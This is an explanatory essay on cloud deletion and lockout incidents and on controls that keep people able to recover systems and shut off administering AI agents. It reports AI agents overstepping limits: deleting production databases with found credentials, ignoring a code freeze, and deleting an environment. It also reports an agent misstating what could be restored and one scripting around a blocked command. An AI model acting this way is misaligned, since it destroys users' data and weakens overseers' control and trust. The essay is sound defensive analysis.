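UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost an entire private cloud in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traced the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term, and the system automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google normally notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no notice.

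Atlassian's monitoring had missed the deletion of its sites for a similar reason. The script used a standard deletion procedure, so nothing looked abnormal, and Atlassian learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket. Both companies' warnings depended on how a deletion had started, but they needed to detect that something in daily use had disappeared.

UniSuper (2024) reported in a joint statement with Google that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. Google later said the deletion affected one private cloud spread over two zones of a single region. On either account, the second copy belonged to the same subscription and was deleted with it. Backups in Google's separate storage service survived, although they were in the same region, and UniSuper had further backups with another provider. Staff of both companies spent several days rebuilding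 the network and security settings and the applications. The first member services were due back a week after the outage began, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted*.

### Why nobody can restore a missing log entry

On 2 September 2024 Microsoft changed its log collection service and triggered a bug in the programs that gather log entries on its machines and upload them. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* quotes Microsoft's review of what followed. The part of the program that uploads entries gradually froze, while the rest kept collecting them and saving them in a local store of fixed size. Restarting the program would upload the delayed entries still in the store, but once the store was full, each new entry overwrote the oldest, which was then permanently lost.

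Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but only began restarting the programs periodically two weeks later, which partly worked, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* (2024). The affected records included Entra sign-in and activity logs, which an organisation would consult to find out who had changed its access rules. Some services had gaps until 3 October.

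This loss differs from Atlassian's because someone can copy the current contents of a site or a policy in advance. If every copy of a policy is lost, an administrator can still write a new one that does the same job. A log entry is evidence because a system recorded the event when it happened, so an entry written afterwards can't replace it.

Copies of the system's settings cannot fill the gap either. Suppose the example firm's agent adds an account to the administrators' group at 10 a.m. and removes it at 11. The daily backups from before and after are identical, so only the log could show that the account had administrator powers for that hour. Microsoft had not notified at least two companies with missing logs, according to Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher. Such a company could easily mistake the missing entries for a period without activity.

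A second log store helps only if it receives its entries independently of the first. Many Microsoft customers also sent their Entra logs to Sentinel, a separate security product, but the entries were missing there too because they came through the same faulty collection process.

Over about three and a half hours in November 2024, Cloudflare permanently lost 55 per cent of the logs it would normally have sent, even though its engineers reversed the original mistake within five minutes (Cloudflare, 2024). A blank configuration file had indicated that no customer wanted logs. An old safeguard responded by sending logs for every customer, which overloaded the system that stores them before delivery. That system had its own protection against overload, but nobody had configured it.

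Sometimes a system never writes the log entry. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) found that for at least four weeks in 2025, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log four types of administrative change, including changes to an agent's authentication and to its logging. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four types later became unreliable again and still was in March 2026.

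### What made a deletion recoverable

A waiting period before permanent deletion helps if the object stops working when the period starts. UniSuper's private cloud had a year's delay before its deletion, but the delay didn't help because everything worked normally and nobody knew about the deadline. Soft deletion disables the object first, so people who need it notice at once and complain while administrators can still restore it. Atlassian received its first complaint eight minutes after the deletion script started, and later promised soft deletion for all customer data. Seven months later, it had reduced the number of services able to perform deletions and was still preparing delayed deletion for whole sites (Atlassian, 2022).

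Nobody uses emergency access accounts from day to day, so nobody complains when one is deleted, and the 30 days for which Microsoft keeps a deleted user could easily pass before anyone notices. An organisation therefore needs an alert when one of these accounts is deleted, or a test sign-in more often than once a month.

UniSuper's case suggests that who can delete a copy matters more than where it is stored. The duplicate in another location disappeared with the original because both belonged to one subscription, while a backup in the same region survived because it belonged to a different service. By this standard, the example firm's backup store protects its data only if the administering agent's role cannot delete from the store. Atlassian's missing contact list shows that the details of who may approve a restoration also need a separate copy.

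Checking for current use would have stopped AWS's clean-up from deleting the active plan, provided that the check was part of the deletion. It would have helped Atlassian less, because many of the deleted sites were inactive. It could also do harm if "use" means recent activity, because an emergency access account would then look unused and be a candidate for removal. Such an account needs an explicit mark to keep it, like the one on Microsoft's signing key. The job that deleted that key was also responsible for respecting the mark, so one bug made the mark ineffective. A lock that the access control system itself enforces, whichever program sends the request, would not have depended on that job.

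The evidence on rehearsal is weaker because these outages differ in too many ways to compare their recovery times. The Atlassian outage comes closest to allowing a comparison, between restorations the company had practised and one it had not. Atlassian had good backups and had practised restoring single sites and whole data stores, but it had never restored hundreds of sites into a running system. Its engineers proposed the faster method on 9 April and began restoring customers with it on 14 April, after adapting their tools and testing it. If they had rehearsed, they might have done those five days of preparation before the outage.

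## Incidents in which AI agents changed or destroyed infrastructure

The software that made those deletions followed steps that somebody had written. In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents meant to write or fix software came up with destructive steps on their own and damaged live systems. At least one party to each incident has described what happened.

### PocketOS: a token for domain names that could delete a database

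PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records, and it stores its data with Railway, a cloud company. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The only account of the agent's steps is in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

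According to Crane, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an API token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one request, and within nine seconds it had deleted the volume that held the production database, the live one that customers rely on.

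Railway's API carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledged in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that anyone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. The other safeguard was a written instruction to the agent never to run destructive commands unless a user asked, although the rule Crane quotes mentions only commands for git, a tool that manages versions of code.

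Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so PocketOS lost access to those too. The newest copy its staff could find was three months old. They restored it and spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect rental cars.

Crane published his post that day and reported that three months of reservations were gone. PocketOS later got its data back, because the off-site disaster backups that Railway keeps for every customer had survived. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and Railway confirmed it. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again, and Tom's Hardware described the restoration as "apparently in full". Some summaries were not updated to reflect this. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production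 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists significant data loss.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, but that excludes most of the outage. In his first post, Crane wrote that he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS could not have shortened the wait, because its staff did not know about the disaster backups and had no access to them.

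Railway now holds volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours, and delays deleting their backups as well. The two sides still disagree about tokens. Crane complained that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers can limit a token to one project or environment, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a program may act but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not which operations it may perform, so a token for changing the live system's domain names could presumably still have deleted its storage.

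### DataTalks.Club: a state file that changed before the command ran

DataTalks.Club offers free online courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Everything known about the incident comes from Grigorev, through his alexeyondata blog post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and his interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

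Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything in that record. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also turned off the agent's permission prompts, so it could act without asking him first.

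The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating all of it again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was doing this, he copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then suggested the destroy command as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev let it go ahead because he believed the state file listed only duplicates. The file now listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

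Grigorev saw the command and thought it sensible, so a prompt asking whether to run it would not have prevented the deletion. As in AWS's race between its Enactors, the judgement was sound for an earlier state of the system but wrong by the time the command ran. Grigorev needed to see a list of what the command was about to delete. Deletion protection, which AWS and Terraform both offer, would also have stopped it, but he had not turned it on.

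The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Its automatic backups disappeared with it, which Grigorev had not expected. He could not open a technical support ticket until he bought a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS staff then found a copy that was not visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and an automated job restores one every night to check that it works. He also runs every Terraform command himself.

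### Replit: the agent was wrong about what people could restore

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted the data in a live database while Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent was working in development, but its permissions also covered the live database. Lemkin had imposed the code freeze only by instructing the agent, and he found no way to make Replit enforce a freeze.

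Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's agent had deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The other details of the incident come from Lemkin's posts.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the function anyway, and it worked. People repairing a system therefore need a way to find out what they can restore without asking the agent that broke it.

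The agents' explanations of their own conduct deserve similar caution. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's agent as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking", and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane treats as a confession. Replit's agent was wrong about a simpler matter than its own motives. A model writes such explanations afterwards, in answer to a question, so they may be accurate, but they are not logs.

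Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

### AWS Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). The Financial Times report relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, resolve a problem without their intervention, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treats such tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve changes, but the engineers did not need that approval in this case.

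In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. Amazon, which is the only source for all these details, added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had enquired about it.

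The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which concedes that they were. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not address the decision to delete and recreate the environment. The newspaper's sources also described wide permissions and a missing approval. The open disagreement is about a second outage, which employees linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

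Neither side described how engineers restored the service. Amazon announced new safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If reviewers check only whether an engineer should have access, and not each change, an agent could later use that access to delete the environment without a second person reviewing the plan.

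A similar dispute arose over incidents at Amazon's retail business in March 2026. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one feature of a series of incidents and mentioned uses of AI whose safeguards were not yet fully established. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread too far.

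### Reports from autumn 2026

News outlets have since reported more cases in less detail. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is about a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) is about an agent with access to a production server.

Two other reports are more relevant to access control. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine review. It instead collected all the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. Someone has to discover that a password has leaked and then replace it, because restoring a backup does not make it secret again. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that staff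 at ServiceNow, a business software company, persuaded a human resources AI agent to change employees' salaries. They did this in an internal security test, so it shows that such persuasion can work but not that anyone has done it maliciously.

Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club was locked out. Grigorev could still open the AWS console, and PocketOS's staff could still restore an old backup. But the agents had access to more than data. Crane describes the PocketOS token as valid for Railway's entire API, and Terraform can manage accounts and policies the same way it manages databases. If Grigorev's state file had listed the administrators' accounts, the same command would have tried to delete them.

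### Whether to blame the agent or its permissions

The argument for Amazon's position is strong. An agent can do only what its credentials allow, so it cannot damage a live system that they do not reach. Grigorev, who could have blamed the agent, agrees. He retells a story from social media in which someone blocked a deletion command and the agent wrote a short program that did the same thing. He concludes that filtering commands is a weak defence and that an agent working in development should have no access to production. This reasoning supports narrower roles and tokens, separate accounts for development and production, and keeping credentials out of files, all of which an administrator can check before the agent starts work.

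The argument for blaming the agent is that permissions do nothing by themselves. A deployment script with its own key would not have searched PocketOS's files for a better one. Abdelwahab argues that an agent's actions are less closely tied to its instructions than those of a person typing a command, and that an agent tends to carry on after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. Grigorev said that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the destroy command. On this view, developers should improve the models and make agents plan first and wait for approval. Crane wants suppliers to require a confirmation that the agent cannot complete on its own, such as one sent by text message.

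| Incident | What the agent did without being asked | What made it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Looked for a token and deleted a volume | The token covered the whole account |
| DataTalks.Club | Replaced the state file, then proposed "destroy" | One setup held both projects, without deletion protection |
| Replit | Changed data during a freeze | A development agent could write to the live database |
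| Cost Explorer | Chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to the Financial Times | The engineer's role was too broad and nobody else had to approve |

In each incident, a change in either column would probably have prevented the damage, so the facts do not establish a single cause. Most of the parties also had a stake in the explanation they gave. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway was defending its platform, and Crane's company had stored the token.

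For coding agents, the argument for narrow permissions is stronger than the argument for relying on good behaviour, because narrow permissions limit the damage even if the agent behaves badly. With wide permissions, the system is protected only as long as the agent behaves well. The agents at PocketOS and Replit had written instructions that should have stopped them, and neither needed to touch live data for the work it was doing.

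That argument is less convincing for an agent that administers access control. The example firm's agent edits the sign-in policy as part of its job, and any role that lets it do so also lets it write a bad policy. The firm can still keep the agent away from the backup store and the emergency accounts. For the policy itself, it needs a safeguard that works whoever is to blame, such as having a second person review each proposed change. Railway's 48-hour delay is another such safeguard, but it covers only deletions, not edits.

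### How often agents and people make these mistakes

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count shows that the four incidents are not isolated, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without also knowing how many similar tasks agents completed harmlessly.

A comparison with people is also missing. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and the newspaper's report gives no figures to support or contradict this. Amazon may be able to find out, because it was closely tracking how many of its developers used AI each week. A fair comparison must match the tasks and permissions, since an agent that makes only small repairs in a test environment will look safer than an engineer who handles emergencies. People make the same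 kind of mistakes, as Atlassian's deletion and the lockouts reported on Microsoft's forum show.

Public reports are a poor guide to how common these incidents are. Some get more attention because an AI agent was involved. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the Cost Explorer outage probably would not have made international news if an engineer had typed the command. But that outage became public only two months later, when employees spoke to a newspaper, and other companies may not have disclosed similar failures. Laboratory tests can measure how often an agent uses a credential it happens to find, but not how often organisations leave one where an agent will find it.

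## The invariants that incidents and guidance support

PocketOS's staff could have discovered on any ordinary day that their token for domain names could also delete a database. Organisations can look for weaknesses like this before an agent does damage, but they first have to decide what must stay true whatever it changes. The incidents and the published guidance together support six conditions:

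1. At least two routes let people sign in and change any policy, and no single failure blocks both.
2. The agent cannot alter, disable or remove either route.
3. The system records every change in a log that the agent cannot edit, erase or switch off.
4. If the agent deletes or overwrites anything people need for recovery, they can restore it during a set waiting period, from a copy that only somebody else can delete.
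5. People can end all of the agent's access without its help.
6. The agent cannot change the check that decides which of its changes take effect.

The six conditions exist to keep staff in control of the system, so they leave out ordinary mistakes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia and could not undo it. A mistake like that harms somebody, but staff who still control the system can correct it.

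Some invariants concern what the agent could do if it tried. These can be false for months without anyone noticing, because the agent has had no reason to try. Staff can test them on a quiet day by using the agent's credentials to attempt the forbidden action on a dummy object.

Much of the guidance comes from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a general catalogue of safeguards in which each organisation fills in its own roles and time limits. NIST plans versions for AI agents, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but by 20 October 2026 the only outline it had released was for predictive AI. For now, organisations have to work out how the general controls apply to an agent.

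### Two ways in that do not fail together

Cloudflare's customers had three ways to sign in, and all of them stopped working when one storage service failed. No two accounts in the same system are completely independent, so an organisation has to write down which failures it intends to survive. Both of the example firm's emergency accounts rely on Microsoft's identity service, as would a third. Two well-designed accounts are enough for smaller failures, but for an outage at Microsoft itself the firm needs something else, such as a support contact that works without signing in.

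Microsoft recommends having two emergency access accounts, both with its highest administrator role, Global Administrator. Most of its other instructions remove something that these accounts might share with everyday ones.

| Microsoft's instruction | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Create the account only in Microsoft's cloud directory | The firm's own servers or an outside identity provider go down |
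| Use a different sign-in method from the other administrators | A phone network or an authenticator app stops working |
| Exclude the account from policies that block or restrict sign-in | Somebody writes a bad policy |
| Make the administrator role permanently active | Nobody can approve a request to activate it |
| Keep credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, and tie them to no one person | A fire, or an administrator who leaves |
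| Make sure credentials don't expire and automated clean-up skips them | The account lapses because nobody uses it |

The instruction about active roles prevents a lockout in which administrators can sign in but cannot activate their roles. To limit the damage from stolen accounts, an organisation can make administrator roles "eligible", which means that people have no special powers until they activate the role. It can also require approval for each activation. If it has named no approvers, or has removed the ones it named, anyone whose Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator role is currently active can approve requests. If all of those roles are only eligible, nobody can approve a request.

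An agent could cause this while making a change that security teams usually want. Suppose a ticket asks it to remove permanent administrator powers, and it changes the last active role to eligible. A check that counted administrators would return the same number as before.

Following the guidance does not guarantee that people can recover a system, partly because the guidance changes. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop page, advises exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But Microsoft now requires multifactor authentication even for emergency accounts when they sign in to its administration sites. An account set up with only a password, as the workshop page allows, would be unable to sign in to those sites in an emergency.

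The only reliable test of an emergency account is to sign in with it. Microsoft wants staff to do this at least every 90 days, and also after changes in IT personnel or in the organisation's subscriptions. They should also perform an administrative task, since an account can sign in and still lack the necessary role. For example, they can create and then delete a sign-in policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without blocking anyone. Microsoft also wants any device needed for signing in to have two network connections that do not fail together, such as office wifi and a mobile network. Brandon Colley, a security consultant writing for Practical 365, considers lack of testing the most common failure of emergency access. Organisations often discover during an outage that their accounts have expired or been disabled. Colley recommends practising twice a year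 under simulated outage conditions.

If an automatic rule replaces some of this, it should check whether each account can still sign in and edit policies. A rule that every blocking policy must exclude both accounts would catch Tuesday's mistake at the example firm, but it is stricter than the condition requires. For example, one of Microsoft's sample policies for emergencies blocks a type of mail program for all users with no exclusions. This is harmless because nobody repairs a sign-in policy through a mail program.

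Attackers would want to steal an account that can change anything and bypasses the sign-in policies, which is the obvious objection to keeping one. NIST nevertheless wants permanent accounts of this kind, which it calls "accounts of last resort", to remain available. It lists emergency accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit, but it uses that term for accounts that staff create in a hurry during a crisis.

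Microsoft's guidance aims to make these accounts hard to use unnoticed. A physical security key in a safe is much harder to steal remotely than a password, and Microsoft's workshop page advises that no one person should be able to retrieve the credentials alone. Every sign-in triggers an alert and a review. Since nobody uses the accounts for daily work, a sign-in must be a drill, an emergency or misuse, so false alarms should be rare. Microsoft's sample alert matches the two accounts by their identifiers, so staff who replace an account must also update the alert.

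For most organisations, emergency accounts are worth having despite the remaining risk. A thief who got the key would face no location or device rules, but the firm's three everyday administrators have the same powers and use them regularly, so deleting the emergency accounts would remove only a small part of the danger. It would also leave the firm with no way back in if a bad policy locked its administrators out.

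### Keeping the agent away from the emergency accounts

A route includes the account, the security key, the administrator role and the policy's list of exclusions. Microsoft suggests putting the emergency accounts in their own group and excluding that group from sign-in policies. Anyone who can edit the group can then break the route by removing an account, or exempt an attacker's account by adding it, without editing any policy. The agent therefore must not be able to edit any of these objects.

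An agent is more likely to interfere with emergency access by carrying out a routine task than through malice. NIST's control on disabling accounts calls for organisations to disable accounts that have been inactive for a set time or no longer belong to an individual. Emergency access accounts fit both descriptions by design. If the example firm's agent received a ticket to apply this control, it could disable both emergency accounts and correctly report that it had done so. NIST does exempt accounts of last resort from automatic disabling, but only in an explanatory passage, not in the control itself.

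Suppliers build in some protection, but not enough. Microsoft's system refuses to delete the last Global Administrator account. But if that account is synced from one on the firm's own servers, somebody can still disable or delete the original there. The safeguard also does not check whether anyone can sign in to the remaining account.

Staff can test this condition by creating a dummy emergency account with the same protections as the real ones. They then use the agent's credentials to try to disable the account, replace its key, take away its role, remove it from the group and write a sign-in policy that blocks it. All five attempts should fail.

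Ordinary permissions can stop the first four but not the last, because any role that can edit the sign-in policy can also write a bad one. The firm must therefore also check each policy's content, which makes the safety of the emergency accounts depend on the safety of that check.

### A log the agent cannot erase

For weeks, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some administrative changes, including changes to logging itself. An organisation that cannot see what an agent changed has to guess which changes to undo.

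The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. The access control system must therefore write the log entries itself, recording each request as it arrives. An agent can keep notes on its reasons elsewhere, but investigators should treat them as the agent's own account.

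NIST's controls let organisations store logs on a physically separate system or on write-once media. They can also let only a few administrators manage logging, give the others read-only access and require two people to approve a deletion. NIST explains that administrators who are subject to an audit may interfere with it. The same applies to an AI agent with administrative powers, which might interfere because of a fault, an attacker's instructions or an overly broad ticket about storage costs.

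The protection must also cover the log's settings. An agent that cannot delete entries could still stop the log from recording new ones, or shorten the retention period so that the system deletes old ones sooner. NIST includes log settings in the audit information that it tells organisations to protect.

A log can fail through tampering or through a fault, so it needs a test for each. To test whether the agent can tamper with the log, staff use its credentials to try to delete a dummy entry, shorten retention and switch off collection. To test for faults, somebody makes a known, harmless change every day and confirms that the matching entry reaches the log store. NIST also asks for an alert when someone tampers with a log, but that alert would not detect a collection program that had frozen, as Microsoft's did in 2024.

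### Deletion with a delay and a separate copy

PocketOS and UniSuper each lost their data and a copy of it in a single deletion, and recovered from other copies that the deletion had not reached.

The condition applies only to what people need for recovery, so an organisation has to list those things. The list will include policies, roles, keys, logs and backups. It should also include the names and phone numbers of the people who approve a restoration, which Atlassian lost along with its customers' sites. The condition covers edits as well as deletions. For an edit, the waiting period is how long the old version stays available.

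Security agencies have written detailed advice on backups because ransomware attackers, who encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment, also try to destroy its backups. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests blocking every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the backup program has permission only to create new backups. Malware that took over the program could then add useless copies but not overwrite good ones. The same limit would suit an AI agent that runs backups.

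NIST's version requires two qualified people to delete any backup the organisation specifies. Microsoft's *Security Control* recommends separate duties and multifactor authentication for deleting backups, changing how long they are kept and changing backup settings. The retention period matters as much as deletion because an agent that can cut it from 30 days to one can destroy the older copies without sending a request to delete them.

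Intact backups are of little use if nobody can reach them, as the example firm found on Tuesday. Westcoast Cloud's *Ransomware Resistant Cloud Backup Datasheet* (2025) quotes another NCSC principle, which includes the warning that an attacker who disables all of a customer's accounts does not need to delete the data. At least one person should be able to sign in to the backup store through an account that the agent's policies do not govern.

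Staff can test the agent's limits by using its credentials to try to delete a dummy backup and to shorten that backup's retention period. They should also restore a sample from the real backups, as NIST recommends, with no help from the agent.

Privacy law can conflict with this condition. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right in some circumstances to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay, but a backup that nobody can alter will still contain that data. NIST acknowledges that laws may impose requirements on backups of certain kinds of information, such as health records, and tells staff to consult their privacy official and lawyers, but it does not explain how to resolve the conflict.

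In practice the overlap is small, because a sign-in policy or a list of roles contains little that a customer could ask an organisation to erase. Logs, user accounts and full backups contain more, but an organisation can design them to reduce the conflict. The log can identify people by number, with their names in a separate list that staff can delete from. Backups can expire after weeks instead of years. Staff can keep a short list of erasures and repeat them after any restoration, so that deleted data does not return to use. Lawyers have to judge whether these measures satisfy a particular law. Where the measures do not, people should be able to shorten the waiting period for the data concerned, but the agent should not be able to.

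Security emergencies rarely need such an exception. If a key leaks, staff must disable it immediately, but the waiting period restricts only its destruction, which can wait.

### Switching the agent off

Tuesday's policy locked out the firm's staff but left its agent running. Locked-out staff need to stop the agent before it makes things worse, and they cannot rely on its cooperation, as Jason Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

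Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to have kill switches for agents and to decommission them securely, because an agent that nobody has shut down properly may keep its access. Disabling one account is often insufficient, for several reasons:

- The system may act on an old decision. NIST notes that removing someone from a group may have no effect until that person next tries to open a file. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that goes on using cached permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its tools.
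- The agent may hold tokens that remain valid for a time. Microsoft advises revoking the tokens of privileged accounts after a disruption, which forces them to sign in again.
- The agent may have copied keys that belong to other accounts, as PocketOS's agent did when it found a token in a file. Staff have to replace every key it could read.
- The agent may have created other accounts or started other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of approved agents and keys, with the system refusing any that are not on it. People should control the registry.

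If a kill switch stops the program without withdrawing its permissions, anyone who has copied the agent's key can still use that key. Stopping the program is still a useful first step when nobody can sign in, as long as staff can reach the machine it runs on.

For a realistic test, staff give the agent a long, harmless job. An administrator then signs in with an emergency account and follows the written shut-off procedure while a colleague measures how long the system keeps accepting the agent's requests. Afterwards, they search the log for activity by anything the agent created. They should also look for half-finished changes, because an agent that stops midway can leave settings in a state nobody intended.

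### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The filter in the story Alexey Grigorev retold failed because it covered only one way of deleting. NIST describes a better design called a reference monitor. It applies to every request, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to test completely.

An administering agent makes this harder to achieve because its job includes changing access rules. NIST's strictest form of access control bars ordinary users and programs from changing those rules, so the agent could not work under that restriction. The organisation has to separate the rules that the agent may edit from the rules that govern the agent, which only people may edit. In AWS, the higher-level policies that cap permissions could hold the second set, as long as the agent's role does not let it edit them.

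The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to set constraints that agents cannot override. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a change needs human approval. If an agent sorts its own tickets into routine and high-risk, and only the high-risk ones go to a person, it can avoid review without editing the check by labelling a high-risk ticket as routine.

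Staff should use the agent's credentials to try to change the check's rules, exemption list and code. They should also submit a forbidden change by every method available to the agent, including the website, the API and any scripts it can run, and confirm that the system refuses the change each time.

Testing what happens when the check breaks is equally important, because a broken check could block people's repairs, as the controller at Google's London data centre did. If the example firm's check fails, the system should refuse all changes from the agent but still accept them from the emergency accounts. Staff can confirm this by turning the check off in a drill.

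### Applying the six conditions to the example firm

The example firm already failed these conditions on Monday, before anything went wrong. It kept both sets of emergency credentials and the only spare laptop in one safe, so a fire or a lost combination would have blocked both routes. The agent's role let it remove the emergency accounts from the sign-in policy, and nothing checked the content of its changes. Staff could have found all of these problems by asking a few questions and testing with a dummy account.

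Suppose Microsoft's support staff end the lockout and the firm fixes these problems. It buys a second laptop and a second safe for another building. It adds a check that refuses any change that would stop either emergency account from signing in and editing policies. The check covers every account with the agent's role. The firm moves the log and backup stores to a separate subscription that the role does not reach. It also writes a shut-off procedure in which staff disable the agent's account, revoke its tokens and replace the keys it could read.

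The firm then lets the agent create accounts for software. The following week, the agent gets a ticket to run its longer jobs at night without delaying its daytime work. The agent creates a second account with the same role and schedules the jobs under it. Both emergency accounts still work, and the agent cannot alter them. The log records the new account. The agent has deleted nothing and has not changed the check. But an administrator who follows the shut-off procedure will now disable only the first account and leave the second active.

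The change meets five of the six conditions but fails the one about ending the agent's access. It is a sensible way to organise the work, and a reviewer who looked only for lockouts would approve it. It would have met all six if the procedure had told staff to disable every account with the agent's role. Whether people can shut off the agent therefore depends partly on the written procedure, so a program that inspects only the system's settings could not detect the failure.

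### Which conditions people may suspend

The promise of two working routes is hardest to keep during a serious break-in. If attackers have stolen administrators' credentials, cutting off everybody, including the emergency accounts, may be the quickest way to stop them, but it would also lock out the responders and might leave an attacker's software account running. The responders should first sign in through one emergency account with a key from the safe and confirm that nobody else has used it. They can then close every other route, including the second emergency account, and reopen them one at a time with new credentials. The firm has only one route during this period, so if that fails it must rely on Microsoft. This risk is reasonable for a few hours if the people responsible choose it deliberately.

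NIST's catalogue includes an exception of this kind, called an "audited override". People in specified roles can bypass automated access controls under specified conditions, such as a threat to human life, and the system records what they do. The restrictions on the agent need no such exception, because a person with the right authority can always make the change instead.

| Condition | What is absolute | What a named group may suspend |
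|---|---|---|
| Two human routes | At least one always works | The second route, while responders replace stolen credentials |
| Protected routes | The agent can never alter them | Nothing |
| Protected log | The agent can never erase it or switch it off | Retention of particular entries, if the law requires deletion |
| Delay and separate copy | The agent can never shorten the delay or delete the copy | The delay for particular data, if the law requires deletion |
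| Ending the agent's access | People can always do it | Nothing |
| Protected check | The agent can never change it | The check on people's own repairs |

The organisation should name the group in advance, and the agent must not be able to change its membership. Each suspension should be logged and end automatically after a set time. After using an emergency account, staff should replace its credentials, as Microsoft advises.

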